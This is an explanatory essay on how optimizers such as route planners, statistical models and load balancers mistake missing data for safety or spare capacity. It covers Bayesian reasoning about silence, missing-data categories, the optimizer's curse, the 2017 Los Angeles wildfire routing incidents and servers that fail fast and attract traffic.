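# When optimizers treat missing data as a sign of safety or free capacity

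## What silence can and cannot tell an optimizer

An optimizer is any system that scores a set of options and picks the one with the best score. Examples include route planners and trained models that rank films for a viewer or treatments for a patient. The scores come from incomplete data. Silence is the absence of a signal that somebody could have recorded, such as no cars on a road, no complaints from a street, or no failures in a log. A system cannot rank a blank against a number, so programmers give it a fallback value to use when it has no observation of an option. If that value is too favorable, the system ranks the unmeasured option above the measured ones.

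Treating missing data as a sign of safety or free capacity does most harm when whatever makes an option bad also stops it from producing data. During the 2017 Los Angeles fires, navigation apps steered drivers toward emptied streets because a closed road carries no traffic, and a road with no traffic looks fast. The same error occurs in load balancers (programs that divide requests among servers), databases, recommender systems, machine learning from logged data, and public services that wait for complaints. People also make it when they believe an AI system is safe because nobody has logged a failure. Yet silence is often good evidence that nothing is wrong, and people rely on it when they sleep in a house with a smoke alarm. Whether it is good evidence in a given case depends on two probabilities.

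### Weighing a silence

Bayes' rule, written in odds, compares them:

posterior odds of a hazard = prior odds × P(silence | hazard) / P(silence | no hazard)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. P(silence | hazard) is the probability of silence when the hazard is present.

Suppose one road in a hundred is impassable, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. An impassable road yields no traffic data 90% of the time, and an open road yields none 10% of the time. Missing data is therefore 9 times as likely on an impassable road (0.9 / 0.1), which raises the odds to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A road with no data is still probably open, but it is about eight times as likely to be impassable as the prior suggested. A planner that treats the missing data as a sign of light traffic revises its estimate in the wrong direction.

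Suppose a working smoke alarm stays silent in 10% of fires and on 90% of nights without one, with burnt toast setting it off on the other 10%. If the prior probability of fire is 1%, silence lowers the odds to 1 to 891, a probability of about 0.1%. Without a battery, the alarm is silent whether or not the house is burning. Both probabilities of silence are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and the probability of fire stays at 1%.

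The alarm and the traffic count differ in how a hazard affects the signal. A fire sets off the alarm, but a hazard on the road lowers the count, because traffic depends on the road being in good order.

Many real alarm-type signals are faint. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is only very weak evidence that the creature never lived. Weak evidence can add up, however. If a dangerous junction draws a complaint on 5% of days and a safe one never does, one day without a complaint lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.95%, but a hundred such days lower it to 0.006% if the days are independent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the complaint line has been broken all along, P(silence | hazard) cannot fall below 0.1, and the probability of danger stays at or above about 0.1%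 however long the silence lasts.

The formula also needs probabilities that often nobody can supply. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to what the paper calls the Probabilistic View, on which absence counts only where finding evidence is highly expected. Geologists who study the distant past argue from absence even though they seldom expect to find much. Brewer explains that an absence gives researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. This is a limited objection to the odds formula, which requires only that silence be likelier under one hypothesis than under the other. But it is good advice for a live system, where the useful response to a gap is often to find out what caused it. The philosopher Sober adds that when observers fail to see one thing but see another in its place, the principle of total evidence obliges them to use the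 stronger statement of what they observed. For example, "no cars since four o'clock, after forty a minute all afternoon" is stronger than "no cars on this road" and points much more clearly to a closure.

### Why data go missing

Statisticians' terms for the causes of missing data go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the three standard categories with a weighing scale.

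Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every case has the same chance of being missing. For example, a scale's battery may run out by chance, leaving some weights unrecorded. Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance is the same within groups defined by the observed data. The scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the analyst knows which surface each object was on, and on each surface the failures are unrelated to weight. Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything observed. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the heaviest weights are the most likely to be missing. This is an example of self-censoring, in which a value affects whether it is recorded.

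The names mislead people, since data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a very strong pattern, provided the observed data account for it. The term has confused specialists too. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found two definitions in use. Rubin's own concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. They recount an exchange between two statisticians about a dataset with no gaps, drawn from a process that could have hidden some values because of their size. One called the data missing at random and the other disagreed, and each was correct by his own definition. The stricter definition is the one that matters for an optimizer that will keep collecting data, because a complete record today does not rule out a process that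 hides the bad cases tomorrow.

If data are missing at random (MAR), a hazardous road and a safe road that look alike in every observed respect are equally likely to have missing data, so the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and a gap adds nothing to what the observed data already show. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that make a sequence of decisions on partial information, such as a doctor treating a patient whose heart rate sometimes goes unrecorded. Under MAR, the probabilities of missingness cancel out of Bayes' rule when the doctor updates a belief about the patient. They do not cancel when the doctor plans ahead, because the chance of missing data tomorrow affects what is worth doing today. In one of the paper's self-censoring examples, a feature goes missing 50% of the time when its value is x and 90% of the time when its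 value is y, so a gap multiplies the odds of y by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Silence is therefore informative only when data are missing not at random, as with the smoke alarm. An optimizer goes wrong when it mistakes the direction in which silence shifts the odds, or assumes a ratio of 1 when the ratio is different.

Earnings surveys show self-censoring on a large scale. Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Trouble in the Tails?*, studied the yearly earnings supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. By 2015, earnings were missing for 43% of the workers it covered, because they had skipped the earnings questions or the whole supplement. The Census Bureau fills each gap with the earnings of a respondent who has similar characteristics. This fallback works if the data are missing at random. Bollinger and colleagues tested that assumption by linking the 2006–11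 surveys to Social Security earnings records, which include the people who had not answered. They found that it did not hold, because people with very low and very high earnings were the least likely to answer, even after allowing for a long list of characteristics.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the process that determines what gets observed is related to what is being measured. Estimates of average earnings were nearly right, but estimates of the gaps by race, gender and education among very high or very low earners were off by more than 20%. An optimizer searches for extremes, such as the lowest cost or the highest return, and a dataset that is accurate on average may be inaccurate there.

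More data of the same kind will not fix self-censoring. Suppose that of a hundred road sensors, sixty report an open road and forty report nothing. The record would be the same whether the forty silent roads were all open or all blocked by something that also disabled their sensors. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, state the general result that, without further assumptions, the observed data alone never determine the distribution of a self-censoring variable. Outside information can make up for this, and they point to work by other statisticians that uses a baseline or follow-up measurement of the same subjects to recover the missing information.

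### How the unmeasured option wins

So far the gap has just sat in the data. An optimizer goes looking for it.

A commuter has ten routes to work. Nine have measured travel times of between 22 and 30 minutes. The tenth has no measurements, so the planner gives it a fallback value of 18 minutes, perhaps its length divided by the speed limit, and always chooses it. Suppose the tenth route does take 18 minutes on 95% of trips, but is blocked on the other 5%, which take 200 minutes. Its true expected time is 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 200 = 27.1 minutes, about five minutes longer than the best measured route.

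The planner's estimate was exactly right for nineteen trips in twenty, so the error is hard to notice. A commuter who takes the route ten times has a 60% chance of never meeting a blockage. Yet the tenth route stops being the best one once the chance of a blockage passes 2.2%. A check on average accuracy wouldn't catch the problem either, because a bad fallback value on one road in a thousand barely changes the mean error across a city's map. But the planner searches for low times, so it will send drivers to that road whenever it lies on the way.

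### The optimizer's curse

In that example the fallback value was too low from the start, but selection causes trouble even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the best estimate will still tend to turn out worse than estimated. The optimizer picks it partly on merit and partly because the estimate happened to err in its favor, and that error does not improve the outcome.

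In their simplest case, several options have equal value, and the estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed noise. With three options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. For the commuter, if ten routes all take 25 minutes and each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the lowest estimate will average just under 19 minutes, but the trip will still take 25.

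*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for the general case. The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The pick's estimate therefore overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate overshoots its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overshoot averages zero, so the pick's overshoot averages zero or more.

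The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first printed. In that setting, the optimizer makes the correct choice 73% of the time but still overestimates, on average, what it will get.

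The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence, which includes the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The number of competitors matters, as it does for the optimizer. In experiments that the same review describes, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some.

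*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse inflates a naive estimate of the payoff, but the choice itself may be sound. When all the options are equally noisy, the one with the highest estimated payoff is still the best choice. This is no longer reliable when some options are measured much less well than others. Suppose an optimizer picks the route with the lowest estimated time from ten routes that all truly take 25 minutes, nine with a standard error of 1 minute and one with a standard error of 10. It picks the badly measured route about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were measured equally well. When it does, its estimate for that route is about nine minutes too low on average. It would still pick that route often even if the true time were 30 minutes.

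Smith and Winkler propose treating estimates with "disciplined skepticism", using Bayesian methods to pull each one toward a prior expectation, with noisier estimates pulled further. If routes of this kind average 26 minutes and their true times have a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of 16 minutes with a standard error of 10 moves to about 25, while the same estimate with a standard error of 1 moves only to 17. Ben-Haim raises the difficulty of where to get the prior distributions.

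The remedy also determines a neutral fallback value. An option with no data is the extreme case of a noisy one, so its score should be pulled all the way to the average for similar options. Those options must be similar in lacking data, too. If data goes missing more often for dangerous roads than for safe ones, the fallback should be the average for roads with missing data, which is worse than the average for all roads.

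### Filling the gap

Modern systems seldom show the gap to anyone. A statistical model fills it with a prediction, and the optimizer then searches the predictions for errors in its favour. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built a simulation of refugee matching, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities so as to raise employment, and rigged it so that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual evaluation has a model predict how each refugee would have fared in cities where they never lived. It reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real matching algorithms run from 22% to 75%, and 53 of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they reviewed used this kind of evaluation. (One of the refugee-matching teams, shown the critique, has since established gains by a method that does not depend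 on such a model.)

A standard precaution is to choose the policy on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other. Bastani and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because models trained on the two halves can share a bias. One source is regularization, which keeps a model from fitting noise but also pushes its estimates toward zero where data are thin. When the score counts delays, faults or deaths, zero is the best possible score, so this bias can make options with little data look better than they are.

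A favourable value for missing data is often accidental, as when a program adds up an empty list of faults and returns zero. Sometimes designers choose one deliberately so that a learning system will try unfamiliar options.

If the planner instead uses an unfavourable filler, such as 60 minutes for any unmeasured road, it will never send a commuter into a closure for want of data, but it will also never use a good new road. Trips by delayed drivers may expose an over-optimistic guess, but nobody takes a road wrongly scored at 60 minutes, so no trip ever corrects that estimate.

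The remaining choice is to mark the option as unknown and keep that mark until the decision is made. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on 5,188 records from a commercial service that rates organizations' computer security. Many checks were blank because they did not apply. For example, an organization without a given mail-security mechanism has no settings for it to inspect. A model given explicit information about which checks applied predicted the ratings better than simpler models did, and the same information helped to flag unstable predictions. Organizations with low ratings also tended to have fewer applicable checks, so the number of blanks was itself a warning sign. These blanks had a known cause, which makes them easier to handle than missing data from a sensor that has stopped for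 no stated reason. Even when gaps are marked, a planner that must choose a road still needs a rule for "unknown", such as asking a human or sending a probe.

The choice of filler also affects whether the gap ever closes, because the planner's choices determine the data it uses to make later ones, which creates a feedback loop. If the filler is unfavourable, the planner avoids the road, collects no travel times there, and so keeps avoiding it. If the filler is favourable, the planner sends drivers down the road, but their travel times can correct the estimate only if bad outcomes are reported. Suppose the planner learns only from completed trips, and drivers who meet the blockage on the tenth route give up or lose their signal. The 95% who get through each report 18 minutes, and the other 5% report nothing. After a thousand trips, the measured average is 18 minutes, the same as the fallback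 value, and the planner has 950 observations supporting it.

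## Navigation apps and the empty roads of the 2017 Los Angeles fires

As the Skirball fire burned near Bel-Air on December 6, 2017, authorities closed parts of Interstate 405, the main freeway between the San Fernando Valley and the west side of Los Angeles. The closure sent thousands of drivers looking for other routes through the hills, the insurance magazine Carrier Management reported. Commuters there rely heavily on Waze and Google Maps, both owned by Google. Some of the routes the apps suggested ran through streets where residents had been ordered to evacuate.

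Reporters from USA Today tried to get around the fire with Waze and ended up at police and fire barricades, on Bel-Air roads that led straight into the fire, according to a summary on a car-technology site, *Why Waze isn't the best choice for commuters* (2017). Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent there. The television station KARE 11 collected complaints that drivers had posted on Twitter. One driver wrote that Waze had offered to save him 8 minutes by driving through the fire, and another wrote that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still treated the closed 405 as open.

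The police warning was less clear than the first headlines suggested. Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017) quotes a Los Angeles Times report from that Wednesday night that police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps. The next day, officers first told a reporter calling for CNET's *California wildfires* (2017) that they were still working out what to advise. A spokesman, Mike Lopez, then said, "We're not saying not to use your navigation," and advised caution near the fires. The department told Slate much the same, and added that not every app necessarily had the problem.

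On Friday, city councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion about the apps' role in the Skirball fire and the Creek fire, which had also forced large evacuations. According to the motion, the apps directed drivers to those areas because their data indicated no traffic there. In it, Koretz asked the fire and transportation departments to report on their efforts to coordinate with app developers. He told City News Service, in a story that ran on MyNewsLA, that the diverted cars had also caused congestion where officials were trying to get residents out and fire engines in. He thought "a simple change in the program code" would prevent a repeat.

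Waze replied that it was working with the city's transportation department and had marked about 150 closed road segments, which are short stretches of road that a map stores as single units. Its spokeswoman Chelsea Russo told Carrier Management on Thursday that the fires were moving so fast that Waze had trouble keeping up. The count was about 110 on Thursday morning and about 443 by Friday afternoon, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). It roughly quadrupled in a day and a half, perhaps partly because the fires spread and partly because the map was catching up. Nobody published how many roads were actually closed at each moment, which is the figure needed to separate the two causes.

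### How strong the evidence is

Journalists, police officers and ordinary drivers independently reported that apps sent drivers toward the fire, which is good evidence that it happened. The evidence about why is much weaker. The council motion stated the empty-road explanation as fact, but KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), a local public radio report, called it only "possible". None of the press reports from that week cites routing logs, which would show the speeds the apps had assumed for each street, and neither Waze nor Google seems to have published any.

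A simpler explanation is that news of the closures didn't reach the apps in time. City transportation officials told KPCC that a closure report went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before it reached Waze. The city had no such arrangement with Google Maps, which took some of its alerts from Waze, and nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. That casts doubt on Koretz's simple change in the code, because a program can't avoid a zone whose borders it doesn't have. The complaints about the 405 itself also fit this explanation, since the apps would treat a freeway missing from the closure list as open.

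Waze also regularly sent drivers through the canyons on ordinary days. Residents along the pass had complained for years, and another councilman had tried unsuccessfully to have some of the smaller streets removed from its routes. With the freeway shut and the main alternatives jammed, the app would have favored those streets even if they had been only moderately quiet.

These explanations are compatible. Once a map marks a road as closed, the router ignores its speed, so the empty-road error can only happen where a closure is missing from the map. Because the closure list was late, the burning streets remained among the router's options, and the speed estimates then determined how it ranked them. Drivers outside the area could not easily add the missing closures, either. In one post that KARE 11 collected, a user said the app wouldn't let him mark the 405 as closed because he was not there.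 A rule like that keeps out false reports, but it also blocks reports from the people best placed to make them, since they can't get onto the closed road.

Traffic records can settle part of such a dispute afterwards by showing where cars went and how fast they moved, but they can't show which routes an app recommended. After fires in and around Los Angeles killed 31 people in January 2025, emergency planners in a nearby state asked traffic researchers to apply their highway analysis tools to what had happened, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups*.

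### Where a road's speed comes from

Navigation apps estimate speeds from probes, which are phones or vehicles that report their position. The apps take each probe to represent a car, which is not always correct. deCourville (2026) recalls in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that a German artist used 99 phones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps in February 2020.

*Where do speed estimates come from?*, a page in Wazeopedia, the public manual kept by Waze's volunteer map editors, lists three sources. Waze records one speed each time a user crosses a road segment, and its real-time estimate is a rolling average of these speeds, usually over five minutes. The second source is the average speed on that segment in past weeks at the same time of day and on the same type of day. When Waze has neither, it uses the speed limit, which an editor has entered or the program infers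 from the type of road. The page was written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so Waze's method in 2017 may have differed in detail.

HERE, which supplies maps and traffic data to other companies, uses the same order. According to its *Speed value for ETA and Isoline calculation for cars and trucks*, the routing program uses real-time traffic when it is available. Otherwise, it uses traffic patterns stored by month, day of the week and quarter-hour. If it has neither, it uses a reference speed that HERE derives from the road's class, speed category and country. For larger roads, the traffic patterns include a free-flow speed, which is the best speed HERE has observed on that segment during the day. For the smallest class of road, HERE uses the general categories instead.

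All three sources give a speed above zero, and so a finite travel time. None has a value for "impassable". Routers get road closures from a separate list, and if that list is late, the router will treat a closed road as open, even if it uses the lowest of the three speeds.

### Few cars and no cars

An emptied road can look fast for two reasons, and each needs a different fix. For example, suppose a two-mile canyon road with a 30 mph speed limit runs beside a closed freeway. At eight on a normal weekday morning, traffic on the road moves at 12 mph, so the trip takes 10 minutes. The alternative, a boulevard now full of diverted freeway traffic, takes 45 minutes.

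At eight o'clock most residents have left, and three cars cross the canyon road at 30 mph. The real-time estimate of 4 minutes is correct for anyone who was on the road with those cars, but it leaves out why they could drive at that speed. The estimate uses a rolling average of speeds, which would be the same for three hundred cars traveling at 30 mph, so it doesn't reflect the sharp drop in the number of cars.

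At ten past eight the police put up a barrier. By a quarter past, the five-minute window is empty, so the router has no real-time estimate and uses the road's historical travel time of 10 minutes. This is longer than the previous estimate, and in another setting it might count as cautious, since it assumes rush-hour traffic on a road with no cars. The router still rates the road 35 minutes faster than the boulevard. A nearby lane has too few users for any historical data, so the router uses its speed limit and estimates 4 minutes throughout.

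According to Wazeopedia, Waze gives more weight to real-time data as conditions become more irregular, as in a traffic jam. That is sensible on the boulevard, where hundreds of phones report the jam, but there are no phones on the canyon road to supply real-time data. The router therefore compares a live travel time for the congested boulevard with an ordinary day's travel time for the impassable canyon road, and the emergency raises only the boulevard's estimate.

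The drivers who then follow the route do little to correct the estimate. They queue at the barrier and turn around, so their slow speeds count toward the segment before it. The closed segment still has no data, just as the blocked trips in the commuter's example never reached the planner.

### Labeling the filled-in speeds

Some suppliers mark which speeds were measured. INRIX, which sells traffic data to road agencies, gives each speed a score: 30 for a speed measured in the current minute, 20 for a historical average and 10 for a reference speed. It also gives measured speeds a confidence value from 0 to 100, based on how dense the current data are and how well they agree with earlier observations. A router that used these scores, instead of reading only the speeds, could treat a historical or reference speed beside a wildfire differently from a current measurement.

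The filled-in speeds are often poor substitutes. Sharma, Ahsani and Rawat (2017), in *Evaluation of Opportunities and Challenges of Using INRIX Data*, compared INRIX's figures with fixed roadside sensors at 16 sites in Nebraska. They found that real-time data was scarce outside peak hours and on arterials, the main roads below freeway level. They also tried substituting historical data and concluded that this "was not accurate and therefore not advised". INRIX detected recurring congestion better than congestion from incidents, as one would expect where historical averages fill the gaps, since those averages reflect the usual rush hour but can't show a particular day's crash. They recommended installing sensors in places with few probes.

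Sharma and colleagues cite work by Sadrsadat and Young, who found that the share of speeds scored 30 rises with the number of vehicles on the road. A closure removes the vehicles and therefore the measurements, so the data are missing not at random. A speed scored 30 can also be out of date. Sharma and colleagues describe a two-month comparison by Kim and Coifman on a stretch of Interstate 71, in which INRIX speeds lagged detectors in the road by almost six minutes. The confidence measures did not appear to reflect the lag or the repetition of old speeds.

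Labels also don't show why data is missing. A farm road at three in the morning and a street behind a fire barricade may both have a score of 10. To distinguish them, a program needs an estimate of how many cars it would normally detect on each road at that hour.

### Detecting a closure from missing cars

The remedy is to keep the probe count that the speed average discards. Pietrobon, Lewis and Heverly-Coulson described HERE's approach in 2019, and HERE's patent *Method, apparatus, and system for detecting road closures based on probe activity* sets out the steps. The program first uses a year or more of records to estimate how many probes a segment normally carries. It then counts recent probes and calculates how likely that count would be if nothing were wrong. If the likelihood falls below a threshold, the program flags the segment as potentially closed, and another program or a person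 checks it, for instance through a traffic camera. In rare cases, the check may involve asking somebody to drive there.

The patent's example has twelve past counts that average 8.83 vehicles. It models them with a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events occur in a fixed interval. If the average is λ, the probability of seeing none at all is

P(no probes | open) = e^(−λ)

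For λ = 8.83 this is about 0.015%, so a count of zero is very surprising on an open road.

But a surprising count is not enough to conclude that the road is closed. Suppose a company watches a million such segments. If all of them are open, about 146 will yield no probes in each interval by chance. The share of silent segments that are closed depends on how common closures are, which Bayes' rule accounts for through the prior odds. If one segment in a thousand is closed, and closed segments never yield a probe, about 1,000 silent segments are closed and 146 are open, so a silent segment has an 87% chance of being closed.

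With a closed road that is always silent, the rule takes a simple form:

odds of closure after silence = prior odds × e^λ

where λ is now the number of probes the program expected during the whole silence. Keep the prior at 1 in 1,000 and take a road that expects 6 probes every ten minutes. After ten silent minutes the odds are 403 to 999, a probability of about 29%. A further ten minutes raise it to 99%. A road that expects 0.2 probes in ten minutes, or about one every 50 minutes, barely moves.

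| Probes expected per ten minutes | Closed after 10 silent minutes | After 20 minutes | After an hour | Time until closure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 99% | over 99.9% | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 29% | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 5 hours 45 minutes |

Elapsed time matters only because it determines how many probes should have appeared. At this prior, a road is as likely to be closed as open once about seven expected probes have failed to appear, whether that takes twelve minutes on a busy road or most of a working day on a quiet one.

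Closed roads can still produce a few probes, since a resident may leave late or a firefighter may carry a phone with an app running. If the closure model allowed no probes, the program would take a single phone as proof that the road was open. HERE therefore has the model allow for a little activity, such as one probe in three hours on a normally busy highway. Suppose a closed road averages half a probe every twenty minutes, and the program detects exactly one in twenty minutes on the road where twelve are expected. The probability of closure is still about 80%.

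The program described in the patent also reverses the test to detect a reopening. It assumes the road is closed and looks for more probes than a closed road should yield. It can also treat an unusual rise in traffic on one road as a hint that drivers have diverted from a neighboring road that has closed.

### Why quiet roads remain the hard case

The most important streets in an evacuation are often residential, and the method is slowest there. HERE's patent suggests a window of minutes or hours for a highway, but a few days or a week for a residential road. Waiting that long is reasonable for roadworks, but a wildfire emergency would be over by then.

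Even the expected count is hard to get. *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) used vehicle tracks to look for closed roads and found that traffic was extremely uneven, with no tracks at all on some minor roads. The researchers hoped to estimate each road's importance from its type and speed limit in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, but those entries were too sparse. To guard against errors at isolated points, they declared a closure only if the suspicious points covered at least 100 meters of road.

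Pooling data from several streets helps. If 0.2 probes are expected on each of thirty lanes in ten minutes, 6 are expected across all of them. If a barrier has closed the whole neighborhood, ten minutes without a probe on any of the thirty is as strong evidence of a closure as ten minutes without one on a single busy road. *Road closure detection based upon multi feature fusion* (2021) takes a similar approach. It divides the city into grid squares, identifies those where traffic has dropped sharply, and then finds the closed section from changes in where drivers turn. Data on these turns remains available during a closure because it comes from drivers who are still moving. In tests on data from Chengdu, Shanghai and Beijing, the method was more accurate and efficient than existing ones. A HERE patent application by Mubarek also uses neighboring roads, checking a reported closure against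 traffic on the links that lead into and out of the road.

During a fire, a whole area may also send no reports because the phone network has failed. An outage stops reports from open and closed roads alike, so the chance of one limits how strongly missing reports can suggest a closure, just as the chance of a broken complaint line limited what a lack of complaints could show. With a 1% chance of an outage and a prior probability of closure of 1 in 1,000, missing reports can't raise the probability of closure above about 9%, however busy the road normally is. The program needs some sign that phones in the area are still reporting, such as traffic on the next road over.

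Information from outside the traffic data helps most on a quiet street. If the street lies next to a known fire, a prior of 1 in 1,000 that it is blocked is far too low. With a prior of 1 in 10, ten minutes of silence on a street where 0.2 probes were expected raises the probability only to 12%, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the fire's location. A router should avoid a street with that chance of being blocked by a wildfire, but it needs a map of the fire to identify one.

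### What the apps do now

Google has since added such maps. In its 2019 announcement *Updates in Maps and Search to help during times of crisis*, Google promised to show drivers a prominent alert when a crisis might affect their route, and to reroute them around the disrupted area "when possible". It also said its traffic layer would show suspected closures as well as known ones. Google Maps now alerts users when their chosen route enters an area affected by a wildfire, flood or earthquake, and invites them to report closed roads. It also draws wildfire boundaries from satellite data and updates them about once an hour, according to VentureBeat's *Google is using satellite imagery and maps to visualize wildfire size*. That is far quicker than waiting for evidence that a residential street is closed, but Waze said the 2017 fires spread faster than its map was updated.

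Waze has an evacuation-zone feature that addresses the Skirball problem. Google says that during an active crisis, Waze will avoid sending drivers through zones provided in advance, even if that is the most efficient route. Unlike a better speed estimate, this removes the road from consideration. For zones provided in real time, the kind involved in the Skirball evacuation, Google describes an option for drivers to change a destination inside the zone, and cautions that zones change quickly in a crisis.

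Closure lists have also become easier to share. In July 2026 the mapping company Esri began letting public agencies send closures from its software to Google Maps and Waze, according to Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. More than 100 communities contribute closure updates to the program. Elsewhere, drivers still depend on other users and on what can be inferred from traffic data.

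Apps still send people down bad roads to avoid closed or slow ones. In November 2023, Google Maps directed drivers returning from Las Vegas onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologized, but an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026, according to Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*. After a major closure in Coldstream, British Columbia, drivers following Google Maps ended up in muddy fields and on snow-covered closed roads, according to Supercar Blondie's *Canadian authorities warn drivers to be careful using Google Maps*. Both incidents could have happened because the app assumed a favorable default speed on roads with few drivers, but neither account establishes what speeds it used.

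In the clearest recent failures, Google Maps made the opposite mistake and showed open roads as closed. In September 2026 it showed the A9, a trunk road in Scotland, as closed and diverted drivers onto a single-lane country road. Traffic met head-on and some drivers had to reverse out, deCourville reported. Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that residents of three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes. Google said it had fixed the error, though users still reported problems days later. German drivers had a similar problem in June 2025, when the app wrongly showed several highways as closed during a busy holiday period.

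When an app wrongly marks a road as closed, drivers who obey it stay away, leaving fewer phones to show that the road is open. On a trunk road, enough other drivers remain to reveal the error. If a closed road yields an average of half a probe (a phone reporting its location) in twenty minutes, the chance of seeing five or more in that time is under 0.02%, so a test that started by assuming the A9 was closed would have shown it was open almost at once. On a village lane, this might take days. The A9 case also suggests why Los Angeles had officers verify closures before passing them on, even though the delay left burning streets open on the map in 2017.

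User reports involve the same trade-off. When somebody reports a hazard on Google Maps, the app asks other drivers to confirm it, and if nobody does, the report normally expires. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes an October 2026 glitch that kept old reports on the map for hours or even days, which annoyed users because the hazards were long gone. Expiry works well on a busy street, where many drivers pass and would confirm a hazard that was still there. But no one drives past a hazard behind a barricade, so a report that depends on confirmation would expire while the road was still closed.

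## Load balancers that send traffic to broken servers

Large services run the same program on hundreds or thousands of servers, and a load balancer picks one of them for each request. It can rate a broken server as free because the server has no backlog, just as a navigation app can rate a closed road as fast because the road has no slow cars.

Google's *Load Balancing in the Datacenter*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running online services, describes a method called least-loaded balancing. Each client, a program that sends requests, counts its unfinished requests at each server. It sends the next request to the server with the fewest and takes turns among servers that tie. If ten servers have 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1 unfinished requests, the next one goes to one of the five with none. An overloaded server finishes its requests late, so its count rises and clients turn to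 other servers.

A request counts as finished even when the server returns an error, which is often much quicker than doing the work. Google's engineers learned from experience that a seriously unhealthy server may fail every request almost immediately. Its count of unfinished requests then stays near zero, so clients keep sending it more, a problem the engineers call sinkholing.

### Ten servers, one of them broken

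Suppose clients have so much work waiting that they keep each of ten servers busy with exactly one request at a time. Nine servers take 100 milliseconds per request, so each handles 10 a second and together they handle 90. The tenth is broken and returns an error after 1 millisecond, so it gets through 1,000 a second. Its share of all requests is

1,000 / (1,000 + 90) = 92%

If the clients had ignored the counts and sent requests to each server in turn, the broken server would have received 10% of them. When the clients use the counts, the average response time, including errors, falls from 100 milliseconds to about 9. An engineer watching only that average would think the service had improved.

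The broken server's share of requests depends on how busy the service is. If requests arrive at random at 10 a second, most servers are idle most of the time, so the broken one usually ties with them and gets about 11%. At 80 a second, which ten healthy servers could handle, it gets about 30%, because it is nearly always free when most of the others are busy. If clients immediately retry failed requests, the share rises further, because a retry goes back to the broken server whenever the other nine are busy.

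Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Load is not what you should balance* that a server doesn't have to fail completely to attract extra traffic. Suppose one of ten servers fails half its requests in 1 millisecond and handles the rest in the normal time of about 100 milliseconds. It then averages about 50 milliseconds per request and, if every server is kept busy, receives 18% of the traffic. About 9% of all requests fail, compared with 5% if clients sent requests to each server in turn.

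### Counting errors as unfinished work

Google's repair is to count recent errors as if they were active requests, so that a failing server looks busy. The chapter doesn't specify how long an error should count, and the result depends heavily on that. With the fully broken server from the example:

| Time an error stays on the count | Requests per second to the broken server | Share of all requests |
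|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.1 seconds | 9.9 | 10% |
| 1 second | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.1% |

A longer period keeps more requests away from the broken server, but it also delays the discovery that somebody has fixed it.

Lumigo's *Implementing health checks*, a summary of an article by an Amazon engineer, calls the same failure a "black hole" and offers another fix, which is to slow failed responses to the average time of successful ones. In the ten-server example, this reduces the broken server's traffic to an equal share, so a tenth of requests still fail. The fix also won't work if the server is too broken to delay its own errors.

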